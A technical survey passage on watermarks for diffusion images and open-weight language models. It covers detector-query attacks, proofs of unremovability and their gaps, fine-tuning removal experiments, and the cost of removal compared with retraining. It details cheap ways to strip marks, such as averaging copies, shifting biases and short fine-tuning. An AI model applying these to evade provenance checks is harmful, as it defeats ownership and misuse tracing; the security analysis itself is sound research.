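The defence rotates the marked latent with a secret matrix $A$, and the detector reverses the rotation before reading the signs. Gaussian noise has no preferred direction, so an attacker learns nothing useful about $A$ from marked latents. Any change the attacker makes therefore becomes, once the rotation is reversed, a change of the same length in a random direction. Lee and colleagues prove that no efficient attacker without detector access can do noticeably better than adding random noise of length $\varepsilon$.

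The theorem requires the original watermark to be undetectable and its detector to be "well-behaved", meaning that every point close enough to a marked latent also counts as marked. The second condition excludes a detector with a hidden off switch, such as a short pattern that cancels the mark wherever it appears.

The theorem's limit applies to how far an attack moves the latent, not to how much it visibly changes the image. A secret rotation therefore does not stop the crop-and-stretch attack of Francati and colleagues, which moves the latent about as far as replacing it with an unrelated one would.

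### What batched access reveals

Lee and Chang (2026), in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, broke the rotation defence by adding detector queries to the game:

1. The attacker receives marked and unmarked latents.
2. The attacker submits a list of queries all at once, as many as they can prepare in polynomial time.
3. The attacker receives all the verdicts.
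4. Only then does the attacker receive the target, which they may move by at most $\varepsilon$.

Their attack adds many random noise vectors to one marked latent, at a strength that only sometimes defeats the detector. The vectors that succeed tend to be longer along the directions in which the detector checks signs. Independent component analysis, a standard statistical method, can recover those directions from the successful vectors and so reconstruct $A$. The attacker can then flip the signs that require the least change in every later picture.

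Recovering $A$ takes on the order of $d^2$ queries, or about 268 million for $d = 16{,}384$. Lee and Chang ran this many in about 23 hours on five GPUs. The recovered directions had an average alignment with the true ones between 0.87 and 0.99, depending on how many errors the detector tolerated. Perfect alignment is 1, and random guesses average about 0.01. If an online detector allowed each account 5,000 queries a day, the attack would take one account 147 years, but 10,000 accounts could finish it in less than a week.

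Lee and Chang's own scheme uses a new rotation for each picture. The signs in the first half of the latent encode a random number $r$ with a pseudorandom code. The signs in the second half hold bits that a pseudorandom function computes from $r$. The owner rotates the second half with a one-time matrix generated from $r$, then rotates the whole latent with the long-term matrix $A$. The detector reverses the rotation by $A$, decodes $r$ from the first half, uses it to reverse the one-time rotation, and checks the bits in the second half.

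The detector must tolerate fewer errors in the second half than in the first. For $d = 16{,}384$, the theorem requires a gap of about 3.7 percentage points between the two tolerances. Noise strong enough to spoil the first half will almost certainly spoil the second half too, so the result depends almost entirely on the second half. The attacker can learn about the rotation used in one picture's second half, but the next picture has a different rotation.

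The theorem states that, for every efficient attacker in this game,

$$\Pr[\text{attacker wins with } \varepsilon] \le \Pr[\text{noise of length } \sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon \text{ wins}] + \text{negligible}.$$

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ appears because the one-time rotation mixes directions only within a fixed half of the space. An attacker may learn which half that is and concentrate the whole change there. A change of length $\varepsilon$ spread over $d/2$ directions affects each one as strongly as a change of length $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$ spread over all $d$. In the experiments, the recovery attack revealed nothing useful about the new scheme's long-term matrix.

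Batching prevents the attacker from using one answer to choose the next query, which rules out the searches in the sensitivity attack. The order of the game also prevents the attacker from asking about the target. The theorem therefore does not cover an attacker who edits a picture, checks it and edits it again, as most people with access to a public detector would.

Lee and Chang do not claim security against adaptive queries, and they outline an attack that would probably recover the long-term matrix with on the order of $d^2$ such queries. They argue that rate limits and delays would hinder the attacker because each query depends on earlier answers. These measures may help less than they suggest, because the attacker in the sensitivity attack can probe all the coordinates in parallel and needs only about 30 rounds of queries, however many coordinates there are.

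### Who may run the detector

Rate limits work best against attacks that need many queries. A limit of 40 queries a day would have made Westfeld's attack impractical from a single address, but it would barely affect someone checking a few edits of one essay. Attackers can also spread their queries over many accounts.

Randomising the threshold makes individual answers less reliable, but an attacker can repeat similar queries and average the results. El Choubassi and Moulin (2007), in *Sensitivity Analysis Attacks Against Randomized Detectors*, report a successful attack on such detectors. Their game-theoretic work suggests that designing the detector for slightly wrong statistics of ordinary images can slow the attack, though not prevent it. In one example, the exponential rate at which errors decline with image size became 6% lower, while each measurement gave the attacker about one eighth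 as much information. The attacker would then need about eight times as many measurements.

One-time keys such as Lee and Chang's rotations limit the damage to one picture at a time, but do not protect a picture that the attacker can keep testing with the detector.

Restricting the detector to trusted verifiers deals with both large and small attacks, as long as the verifiers do not misuse or leak their access. Anthropic's private preview of the detector for Claude's text watermark follows this approach. Google has been more open with SynthID. Lee and Chang note that the public can already use its detector and that Google has announced an API, which would allow batched queries. They also mention a popular open-source project that approximates the SynthID detector, so an attacker may not need official access.

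### Proving ownership without guiding removal

A secret test is less useful to a model owner who has to convince other people, such as a judge, because they have to trust the owner's report. But making the test public lets a thief check each altered copy before releasing it. The sensitivity attack would work almost unchanged on a weight watermark like that of Uchida and colleagues, because that watermark's detector also compares a weighted sum with a threshold.

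A dated commitment solves part of this problem, but opening it in public would show every other thief which triggers to remove. A zero-knowledge proof, which Bogdanov and colleagues suggest for their two-query test, would convince outsiders without revealing the key.

Such a proof does not give the thief a detector as long as the owner decides which models to test. The thief could still release an altered model and see whether the owner sues, but few attackers could risk many queries of that kind.

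## A watermark in open weights with a proof of unremovability

A lasting watermark on a language model with published weights has to be in the weights, and an attacker has everything except the key. In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ and colleagues designed the first such watermark with a proof of unremovability. The owner can detect it either in the weights or in about 300 tokens of the model's text.

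### A game with an ideal model

The proof limits what the attacker knows instead of how long the attacker can compute. It assumes an ideal model, described by a list of $n$ numbers $w^*$, whose text is of perfect quality by definition. The game has three steps:

1. The owner picks a secret key and uses it to turn $w^*$ into a marked list $w_{\text{wat}}$.
2. The attacker receives $w_{\text{wat}}$ and returns another list $z$.
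3. The attacker wins if the detector finds no mark in $z$ and $z$ lies within a fixed distance of $w^*$.

Loss of quality therefore means Euclidean distance from the ideal model, which the attacker never sees. The theorem assumes that, after seeing the marked model, the attacker's beliefs about $w^*$ form a Gaussian distribution centred on $w_{\text{wat}}$, with the same spread as the mark, so the marked model is the attacker's best guess at the ideal one. An attacker who could train an equally good model would know more than this, so the assumption excludes retraining. Christ and colleagues cite the random-walk theorem as another reason to restrict the attacker's knowledge.

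### The mark and its two detectors

A bias is a fixed number that the last layer of a language model adds to a token's score in every context. Raising a token's bias by 0.5 multiplies its odds by about 1.65. The owner adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\varepsilon$ to each of the $n$ biases, one per token in the vocabulary. The list of noise values, $\Delta$, is the key.

To test a suspect model's weights, the owner subtracts the original biases from the suspect's, multiplies each difference by the matching entry of $\Delta$, and adds up the products to get a score. The marked model scores about $\varepsilon^2 n$, while an unrelated model with similar biases scores close to zero. The detector reports a watermark only if the score is at least $\tau\varepsilon^2 n$, where $\tau$ is a threshold between 0 and 1, and the suspect's biases lie within a set distance of the marked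 ones.

To test a text, the owner lists the distinct tokens in it and adds up their noise values. Tokens with raised biases appear more often than they otherwise would, so the sum tends to be positive. If the model always had many equally likely tokens to choose from, the average noise value of a chosen token would be $\varepsilon^2$. For $k$ distinct tokens, the expected sum would be $k\varepsilon^2$, compared with zero for unmarked text, where the standard deviation is $\varepsilon\sqrt{k}$. This gives

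$$z = \frac{k\varepsilon^2}{\varepsilon\sqrt{k}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{k}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a text with 100 distinct tokens would score 5 and one with 20 would score 2.2. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, a score of 4 would take about 178 distinct tokens. Real text has less entropy and gives a weaker signal. Christ and colleagues tried simply counting tokens with positive noise, as a green-list detector would, which caught significantly fewer marked texts.

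### Crossing a plane in an unknown direction

The two lists $w^*$ and $w_{\text{wat}}$ are points in a space with $n$ dimensions. The detector's threshold is a flat boundary between them, perpendicular to the line that joins them. If $\tau = 1/2$, the boundary lies halfway along that line. For $n = 50{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the points are about $\varepsilon\sqrt{n} \approx 112$ apart. An attacker who knew the direction from $w_{\text{wat}}$ to $w^*$ would have to move only 56 to reach the boundary, and the model would improve along the way.

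As with random noise against an image watermark, a move in an unknown direction is mostly wasted. Of a distance $R$, only about $R/\sqrt{n}$, or $R/224$, typically lies along the line, and that part is as likely to lead away from the boundary as towards it. The chance of crossing is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{(1-\tau)\,\varepsilon n}{R}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. For $\tau = 1/2$, this gives:

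| Length of the change | Typical change per bias | Chance of removal |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | 0.5 | practically zero |
| 2,500 | 11 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 6,300 | 28 | 2.4% |
| 12,500 | 56 | 16% |

Under the theorem, an attacker needs a change of about $\varepsilon n/\sqrt{\log n}$ to have more than a negligible chance of removing the mark. With base-2 logarithms and constants ignored, that is about 6,300, or 57 times the length of the mark. A change of 28 to one bias multiplies a token's odds by more than a trillion, so the model would write nonsense. The certified radii for trigger sets are much smaller relative to the weights because they also cover attackers who know the best direction.

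The accompanying proof that the weight detector rarely flags unmarked models mistakenly treats the length of the mark as about $\varepsilon n$ instead of $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. With the proof's distance limit of $\varepsilon n/2$ and $\tau = 1/2$, the detector would flag some fixed lists of biases about 15% of the time, even though they don't depend on the key. The mistake matters little in practice because a model with such biases would be useless, and a smaller distance limit repairs the proof.

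The distance limit also gives attackers an easy way to evade the weight detector. Adding the same number to every bias doesn't change the model's output probabilities, which depend only on differences between scores. If an attacker adds 60 to all 50,000 biases, the list of biases moves by about 13,400 and the detector, as written, reports no mark. Under the definition, this counts as ruining the model, even though its output probabilities are the same. The owner can prevent the attack by subtracting the average bias before the test.

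### Experiments with OPT models

Christ and colleagues watermarked two open language models, OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B, and had them write stories, essays and code of up to 300 tokens. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.5 or more, the text detector caught at least 80% of watermarked responses from the smaller model, at false positive rates of 1% and 5%. Mistral-7B-Instruct rated the quality of the text out of 100, giving unmarked text an average of 59.9 and watermarked text similar scores.

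They then attacked the larger model by adding more Gaussian noise to the marked biases, with a standard deviation of one, two or five times $\varepsilon$:

- With noise of $1\varepsilon$, the detection rate stayed above 80% for $\varepsilon \ge 0.6$.
- With noise of $2\varepsilon$, quality fell to zero at $\varepsilon = 1$, where the detector still caught at least half of the responses.
- With noise of $5\varepsilon$, quality was close to zero for every $\varepsilon \ge 0.6$.

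Independent noise does not cancel the mark, because it is as likely to reinforce the change to a token's bias as to oppose it. Detection got worse partly because the damaged models produced repetitive text, which gave the detector few distinct tokens to use. At $5\varepsilon$, most responses had fewer than 20 distinct tokens, the minimum for inclusion in the published detection rates. These results are little evidence of whether a competent attacker could remove the mark, since such an attacker would have no reason to choose random noise.

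Christ and colleagues acknowledge that the asymptotic guarantee is weaker at realistic sizes. They show that the chance of missing a marked text is at most $e^{-\varepsilon^4 T}$, where $T$ is the number of distinct tokens. This bound becomes negligible as $T$ grows, but with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ the exponent is only $-0.0081T$. They conclude that a meaningful guarantee needs at least about 125 distinct tokens, while the vast majority of their responses had fewer than 100. Even at 125, the detector could miss up to 36% of marked texts under this bound, and lowering that limit to 1% would take about 570 distinct tokens.

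The bound in the full proof is weaker still. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.5$, all the constants are as favourable as possible, and a response has exactly the minimum number of distinct tokens that the detector accepts. The bound then guarantees nothing until that minimum reaches about 7,900. The detector works much better in the experiments, so the bound greatly underestimates its performance.

### When the attacker knows more

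The assumption about the attacker's knowledge fails for most open models. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that no prominent open model has biases in its output layer. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standard software for LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral models switches them off. To use the scheme, an owner must add a list of biases to the model, and the attacker knows that the originals were all zero. Deleting the list restores the unmarked model exactly, without any data or training. The theorem remains true but does not apply here, because the attacker's best guess at the original biases is zero.

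Rough knowledge is also enough. Suppose the attacker had a guess for each original bias before seeing the marked model, with errors of standard deviation $s$. Moving every marked bias halfway towards the guess halves the weight detector's score, which brings it down to the threshold for $\tau = 1/2$. Going slightly further removes the mark. The resulting biases are at a distance from the ideal ones of about

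$$\frac{\sqrt{n}}{2}\sqrt{s^2 + \varepsilon^2}.$$

For $n = 50{,}000$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, this is 125, compared with 112 for the marked model. An attacker whose guesses are off by twice the size of the mark can therefore remove it with almost no loss in quality. The figure of 6,300 applies only to an attacker who knew essentially nothing about the biases beforehand.

If a model had unknown biases, an attacker could estimate them from ordinary text by freezing the other weights and retraining only the biases. The error in a token's estimated bias would be roughly one divided by the square root of the number of times the token appears, so 100 appearances would determine the bias to within about 0.1. In ten million tokens of text, every token with a frequency of at least one in 100,000 would appear about 100 times or more. With a vocabulary of 50,000, such tokens make up at least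 half of all text. Rare tokens would keep more of the watermark. The method also assumes that the text resembles what the ideal model would write.

Ordinary fine-tuning may have a similar effect. Gloaguen and colleagues applied the scheme to Llama 2 7B with $\varepsilon = 0.6$ and fine-tuned all the weights on web text. After 500 steps, the detection rate at a 5% false positive rate had fallen from 98% to 24%. Perplexity, which measures how poorly another model predicts the text, went from 7.5 to 7.1 (lower is better). Fine-tuning therefore removed most of the signal without the loss of quality seen in the noise experiments.

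The attacker in the game also gets only one marked copy. If an owner releases four copies with different keys, an attacker can average their biases. This reduces the score for each key to about a quarter of its original value, well below a threshold of one half. The average is only half as far from the ideal model as any one copy.

### From biases to other changes

The theorem for the text detector covers only attackers who change the biases, although a real attacker can change any weight. Christ and colleagues argue informally that this restriction matters little. If an attacker could obtain a good unmarked model by making other changes, they could use it to learn how to adjust the biases of the marked model, for example by matching how often each token appears. The adjusted model should then be unmarked too, which would contradict the theorem.

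The argument works best if the new model writes much like the ideal one. A model can be equally good but prefer different words, and matching its token frequencies could then move the biases far from $w^*$. The definition would count that as a loss of quality, so there would be no contradiction. Even where the argument succeeds, it shows only that an attacker who removed the mark by fine-tuning would end up with knowledge of the ideal biases that the theorem assumes they lack. It does not show that fine-tuning will fail to remove the mark.

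The text theorem makes several other strong assumptions. It requires all plausible next tokens to be about equally likely at a constant share of positions. The proof also replaces $e^x$ with $1 + x$, where $x$ is the change to a bias relative to the ideal model. This approximation is tolerable at $x = 0.5$, where it gives 1.5 instead of 1.65, but useless at $x = 28$. The text theorem therefore cannot support the large removal distances that apply to the weight detector. *LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (Abdalla and Vershynin, 2025) calls the evidence "partially rigorous" and its assumptions hard to verify.

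Abdalla and Vershynin propose a scheme that draws fresh noise for every token the model writes. The noise contains a hidden shift that affects $k$ tokens of the vocabulary. An attacker with unlimited computing power could detect the shift from about $k$ samples of the noise, up to a logarithmic factor. Under a conjecture from complexity theory, every efficient method needs about $k^2$ samples, so an efficient attacker with fewer cannot learn the shift.

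This limits what an attacker can learn about the noise, but the attacker may not need to learn it to remove the watermark. A fixed list of biases cannot hold noise that changes with every token, so separate code would have to add it. Someone who has all the other weights and controls the sampling could leave that code out. The scheme therefore seems to protect a model only if the owner keeps control of part of it.

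### Marks without an extra layer

GaussMark, a scheme from 2025, adds secret Gaussian noise to the model's existing weights, so the attacker has no separate layer to delete. To test a text, the owner calculates how a small change to each marked weight in the original model would affect the text's probability, then scores how well those effects line up with the secret noise (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025, *MarkTune*). For any text written without the key, the score follows a standard normal distribution, so the owner can set the false positive rate exactly.

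MarkTune strengthens the mark by training the model to write text with a higher score. A second objective keeps the text close to human writing or to the output of a stronger model. For news text from Llama 2 7B, this raised the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate from 71% to 98%, with almost no change in perplexity. The detection rate was 84% after moderate paraphrasing, compared with 24% for GaussMark, and 27% after heavier paraphrasing, compared with 6% for GaussMark.

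*OpenStamp*, from August 2026, changes the matrix of the output layer instead of adding biases. According to the paper, a fixed list of biases favours the same tokens in every context, a pattern that attackers can reverse-engineer. OpenStamp therefore adds a matrix that maps the model's internal state to a representation of meaning, uses this to select a mixture of several green lists, and raises the scores of the tokens on them. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, which helps the watermark survive rewording.

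The owner detects the mark by comparing a text's probability under the marked model with its probability under the original. At a 1% false positive rate, this test caught 91% of paraphrased texts from Llama 2 7B and 79% from Mistral 7B, while the scheme of Christ and colleagues caught 72% from each. OpenStamp also remained easier to detect than the older scheme during 2,500 steps of further training on web text. After training on instructions, however, it did slightly worse than the older scheme on instruction-following answers from Llama (70% against 71%) and clearly worse on those from Mistral (45% against 59%).

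*OpenStamp* offers no proof of unremovability. The most compute-intensive attack it tested replaced the output layer with random numbers and retrained it on 800 million tokens, after which perplexity was 352, compared with 15 for the marked model. This is weak evidence that the mark is hard to remove, because an attacker would do better to start from the marked layer, which already works, and correct it. The owner also has to keep the original output layer secret, since anyone who had it could subtract it from the marked layer to find the added matrix. This rules out marking a model whose original weights are already public. The detector has no universal false positive rate, because the typical score of unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it.

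The fine-tuning tests of MarkTune and OpenStamp on web text used LoRA, which trains small additions to a model's weights. Gloaguen and colleagues found that full fine-tuning damages watermarks much more. The scheme of Christ and colleagues still had a detection rate of 62% after 2,500 LoRA steps, partly because LoRA does not alter the biases directly. The table shows detection rates at a 5% false positive rate for Llama 2 7B. The third scheme trains the model to imitate text with a green-list watermark.

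| Scheme | Unchanged | Merged equally with the original | 500 steps of full fine-tuning | 2,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christ and colleagues | 98% | 93% | 24% | 23% |
| GaussMark | 99% | 68% | 48% | 29% |
| Imitated green list | 99% | 50% | 35% | 22% |

The merging result makes the first scheme look better than it is. The merging method kept 71% of the noise in the biases instead of half, and an attacker who had the original model would not need to merge it with the marked one.

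Xue and colleagues designed OpenMark to try to make a mark that fine-tuning is less likely to erase. The scheme trains the model together with a small network that defines the watermark, so that the detector relies on a pattern the model can learn. They found that training on text with preferences opposite to the mark's erases it especially fast, so they penalise the model during marking for being sensitive to such training. After 1,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, the detector still caught 37% of texts from LLaMA 3 8B at a 5% false positive rate, compared with at most 23% for the older schemes they tested. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 17%.

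## The cost of removal compared with the cost of retraining

Further training weakens the marks that researchers have put into open weights, so the protection these marks give depends on how much that training costs. The removal-cost ratio measures this:

$$\text{removal-cost ratio} = \frac{\text{cost of stripping the mark}}{\text{cost of getting an equally good unmarked model another way}}$$

If removing a watermark costs 1% as much as training a replacement model, a thief who removes it saves 99% of the cost of retraining. Once removal costs more than retraining, the owner gains nothing by making it even harder. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, which introduces a weight watermark called NeuralMark, uses this reasoning to justify considering only attackers with limited compute, since anyone who could afford to train a new model would have no need to steal one. For the same reason, many researchers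 treat the cost of retraining as the most protection a watermark can realistically offer.

Lederer and colleagues note that some people copy a model because they lack the data, expertise, time or computing power to train one, while others do not want to accept its licence terms or pay its fees. The first group would have to collect data, hire specialists and pay for failed attempts, so the price of one successful training run understates their cost of retraining. For the second group, the cost of removal should be compared with the price of a licence, which may be tiny compared with the cost of training.

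The cost of removal also includes more than compute. Removal may make the model worse, and a thief without the key cannot check whether the mark is gone. Suppose, for illustration, that removal takes \$400,000 of computing time and \$300,000 of specialist labour, that the loss of quality costs another \$300,000, and that the owner has a 10% chance of still finding the mark and winning \$20 million in court. The expected cost is then \$3 million, two thirds of it from the risk of getting caught. If the thief could query the detector and keep working until the mark was gone, most of that risk would disappear.

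### Removal costs for image classifiers

In 2021, Lukas and colleagues measured the effort needed to remove eleven watermarks from classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on the much larger ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. Some of their attacks altered the images before they reached the model, some modified the model's weights, and others trained a new model on the marked model's outputs. The attacker knew which scheme the owner had used but not its settings. The owner and the attacker could each choose the best settings for their method from a list.

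An attack counted as successful if the mark fell below the detection threshold and the model lost at most five percentage points of accuracy. The researchers set each threshold by testing random keys on 20 to 30 unmarked models, so that about 5% of unmarked models would be wrongly detected as marked. The thresholds were low (about 15% of the labels for the trigger set of Adi and colleagues on CIFAR-10). A detector strict enough for a court would need higher thresholds, which would make removal easier.

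No scheme survived every attack. On CIFAR-10, the best attack on each scheme reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, and several watermarks, including that of Adi and colleagues, took negligible time to remove. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by at most two points for ten of the schemes and by three points for the other, the entangled watermark.

One of the most effective attacks was transfer learning, in which the attacker takes a public model trained for a different task and trains it further on the marked model's answers. This took about 40% of the original training time on CIFAR-10 and about a quarter on ImageNet. Combined with label smoothing, which makes the training labels less certain, it removed all eleven marks on both tasks, so an attacker would not need to know which scheme the owner had used. (Lukas and colleagues also write that transfer learning alone removed every mark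 on CIFAR-10, but their detailed results list one scheme, DAWN, as having survived it.)

Training the ImageNet classifier from scratch took 100 hours on one graphics processor and cost \$43. Transfer learning took 23 hours and cost about \$10, or 0.23 times as much, counting only compute. Because the difference was only \$33, Lukas and colleagues concluded that the price of computing would probably not deter anyone. They also noted that no theory guarantees removal is expensive.

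Data was a bigger obstacle. A successful extraction needed at least 500,000 images on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it needed about 20,000 images when the attacker started from random weights and 5,000 with transfer learning. Attackers who had only images from a different domain failed because their copies either kept almost all the marks or were too inaccurate.

### Fine-tuning budgets for language models

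A language model can cost millions of times as much to train as that classifier. In the experiments so far, removing a language model's watermark has taken a much smaller share of the training cost than removing the classifier's did.

Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 32 passages of 512 tokens at each step. Their 500-step attack used about 8 million tokens, and their 2,500-step attack about 41 million. Meta originally trained the model on about 2 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning and the original training take about the same computation per token, so the two attacks used about 0.0004% and 0.002% of the computation of the original run.

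By a standard estimate, training takes six operations per weight per token. If a rented processor performs 200 trillion operations a second and costs \$3 an hour, the 500-step attack would take half an hour and cost about \$1.50, compared with about \$350,000 for the original training. The attack more than halved the detection rates of three schemes with little or no increase in perplexity, although perplexity might not reflect a loss of other abilities.

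These budgets did not fully remove the marks. After 2,500 steps, the detector for the imitated green list still flagged 22 of 100 passages, when it should flag about five of 100 unmarked ones. If the passages were independent, an unmarked model would produce that many flags by chance about once in 250 million times. But passages from one model share habits of wording, so an owner would have to check how much the count varies among unmarked models. Nobody seems to have measured how much training it would take to remove these marks so thoroughly that 100 passages reveal nothing. Removal would have to use nearly 50,000 times as many tokens as the longer attack to match the original training.

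Using more data to train a watermark into a model makes the watermark only a little more durable. Gloaguen and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small older model, to imitate green-list text on about 9 billion tokens, more than 200 times the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detection rate was 84%, compared with 73% for the watermark trained on the usual amount. In a related test, durability stopped improving after about 1.4 billion tokens.

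Marks fade fastest in answers on the subject of the fine-tuning. When researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on maths problems and tested it on maths questions, none of the marks survived in its answers. A thief who adapts a stolen model to sell as a maths tutor may therefore remove the mark from the answers customers see without trying to.

Trigger-based marks can take little training to remove from language models too. In *MEraser*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed ownership marks from several models with fewer than 1,000 training examples. They first trained each model on deliberately mismatched data to disrupt the mark, then on clean data to restore performance. They also found a way to reuse the result on other models without repeating the training, so a thief could spread that work over several stolen models. Some attacks need no training. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*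 (2025), a survey, describes methods that suppress a mark's telltale responses while the model is running. These methods add a little computation to each query instead of requiring it all in advance.

A larger budget does not guarantee a usable model. In the *OpenStamp* attack that reset the output layer, the main drawback for a thief would have been the model's lower quality. Removal can also be temporary. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) describes a mark that partly recovers when someone merges two fine-tuned versions of the marked model. This recovery helps track models that ordinary users adapt and combine, but a thief can avoid merging.

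### What NeuralMark's security boundary measures

NeuralMark has a theoretical "security boundary", but this is not a lower bound on the cost of removal. The owner hashes a secret key into 256 bits, which determine which weights carry the mark. The scheme repeats the bits until every weight is paired with one, then keeps only the weights paired with a 1. A second round keeps about half of the remaining weights. A rival who embeds another mark with a different key will mostly change other weights, which makes the first mark harder to overwrite.

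The detector requires a match of at least 88.29%, which means 227 of the 256 bits. If the hash behaves randomly, the chance that a forger's key matches this well is

$$2^{-256}\sum_{i=0}^{29}\binom{256}{i} < 2^{-128}.$$

NeuralMark's strict threshold makes a false claim of ownership practically impossible, but it does not guarantee that removing the watermark takes much computation. It makes removal easier, because the attacker has to spoil only 30 bits. If the owner accepted a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, the threshold would be 167 bits and the attacker would have to spoil 90. The owner needs the stricter threshold because a forger can try billions of keys in private. A dated commitment to the key would largely prevent this and might allow a lower threshold. The evidence that NeuralMark resists removal comes from experiments, not from the bound on false matches.

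### What a percentage costs and whom it stops

The same removal-cost ratio can mean very different prices. The next table assumes compute is the only cost. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* cites the estimate used for GPT-4, released in 2023. The \$1 billion for a large model in 2026 is assumed for easy arithmetic.

| Model | Training run | Removal at 0.1% | At 1% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier | \$43 | 4 cents | 43 cents | \$21.50 |
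| GPT-4 | \$40 million | \$40,000 | \$400,000 | \$20 million |
| Large model in 2026 (assumed) | \$1 billion | \$1 million | \$10 million | \$500 million |

If removing the watermark from a model like GPT-4 cost \$40,000, the price would stop most students and hobbyists, but few companies. A price of \$400,000 would stop nearly all individuals and many small firms, although a well-funded start-up might pay it to avoid spending 100 times as much on retraining. At \$20 million, only large companies and governments could afford removal, and many of them would probably rather spend another \$20 million for a model they could use openly.

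If removing the watermark from the assumed billion-dollar model cost even 0.1% as much as training it, most individuals would be deterred. At 50%, only a handful of companies and states could afford it. But the fine-tuning attacks on Llama 2 cost far less than 0.1% of the model's training cost. If the 500-step attack cost the same share for larger models, it would cost about \$160 for GPT-4 and \$4,100 for the billion-dollar model. Nobody has shown that the share stays the same, and a thief would also need enough hardware to run and train such a large model.

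### Substitutes and falling prices

Few people would steal a model if they could download an equally good one for free. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best downloadable ones. On 3 December 2026, the gap was 93 days for the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the best American one, Amazon Ergo. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

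Other comparisons give longer gaps between open and closed models for some purposes. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which suggests that public scores may overstate open models' abilities. Running a substitute can also cost money. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the price of using the best open model at 60% of that of the leading closed model.

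These gaps between closed and open models limit what a thief should be willing to pay. Suppose the best closed model is worth \$2 million a month more to a thief than the best open one. If an open model catches up in three months, the theft is worth at most \$6 million. If the stolen model cost \$40 million to train, that is 15% of the training cost, so a mark that cost this much to remove would deter the thief as well as one that cost 50%. An owner may therefore not need a removal cost close to the cost of retraining, but the 500-step attack is still far too cheap for the mark to deter anyone.

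Substitutes also limit what a mark in an open model can achieve. Someone who wants unmarked text can switch to another open model of similar quality instead of removing the mark. Gloaguen and colleagues pointed out that people can avoid the watermark on a paid service in the same way. The removal-cost ratio may then be very high, but only because switching costs almost nothing. The mark would still help identify people who do not switch.

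A watermark's protection weakens with time. If the cost of training a model of a given quality falls by two thirds each year, a model that costs \$40 million today would cost about \$4.4 million to reproduce in two years and \$500,000 in four. Even if removal always cost half as much as retraining, the cost of removal would fall from \$20 million to about \$250,000 over those four years. Attackers will also invent better removal methods, and an owner cannot strengthen the watermark in a copy that someone has already taken.

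But the model loses commercial value at the same time, so the watermark mainly has to last while the model is worth stealing. An owner who finds a suspect service early can also save its answers as evidence before the thief learns of a better attack.

### What the proofs establish about cost

The table compares the main cases by what the attacker has, what the attacker knows, which changes count, and what each result assumes.

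| Case | Access | Knowledge | Permitted change | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger set (Adi and colleagues) | Weights and true labels | The scheme, but not the triggers | Any accurate model, in much less than training time | The backdoor is persistent |
| Music marks (SDMI) | Marked songs and an online checker | Almost nothing about the marks | Anything listeners do not notice | No proof |
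| Pseudorandom functions (Cohen and colleagues) | The marked program and the detector | The scheme, but not the marking key | Just under half of the outputs, if the mark carries a message | Indistinguishability obfuscation |
| Learnable classifiers (Głuch and colleagues) | Weights and the owner's queries | The scheme, but not the correct answers | Any answers with low enough error | The attacker is far smaller than the owner, and the task allows a watermark |
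| Certified radius (Bansal and colleagues) | Weights | Everything, including the triggers | Weight changes shorter than about 1 | The owner can test the weights |
| Planted vector (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Weights | The scheme, but not the vector | No guarantee against removal | Lattice problems are hard |
| Random walk, an attack (Zhang and colleagues) | One marked output | Neither the scheme nor the key | Any change that keeps quality | Two oracles and a walk that mixes |
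| Pseudorandom codes (Christ and Gunn) | Marked text | The scheme, but not the key | Random errors in a constant share of the text | Learning parity with noise is hard |
| Rotated image marks (Lee and Chang) | Marked latents and one batch of detector queries | The scheme, but not the key | Moving the latent by at most $\varepsilon$ | Secure pseudorandom codes and functions |
| Open weights (Christ and colleagues) | All the weights | Little about the original biases | A limited distance from the ideal biases | The attacker's uncertainty is Gaussian |

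None of these results proves that removing a mark from a large neural network takes nearly as much computation as retraining it. The theorem of Adi and colleagues comes closest, but persistency assumes that starting from the marked weights gives an attacker no useful advantage. Głuch and colleagues limit the attacker's computing resources, but to a level far below the owner's. The guarantees for pseudorandom functions do not apply to tasks that a network can learn. The other guarantees assume limits on distance, knowledge or the number of errors, which a real attacker may be able to exceed with little computation.

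A proof for large networks would have to rule out every shortcut that starts from the marked weights, including undiscovered ones. Estimates of the computation needed for retraining also assume the best method known today, and nobody has proved that training a large network from scratch must take that much.
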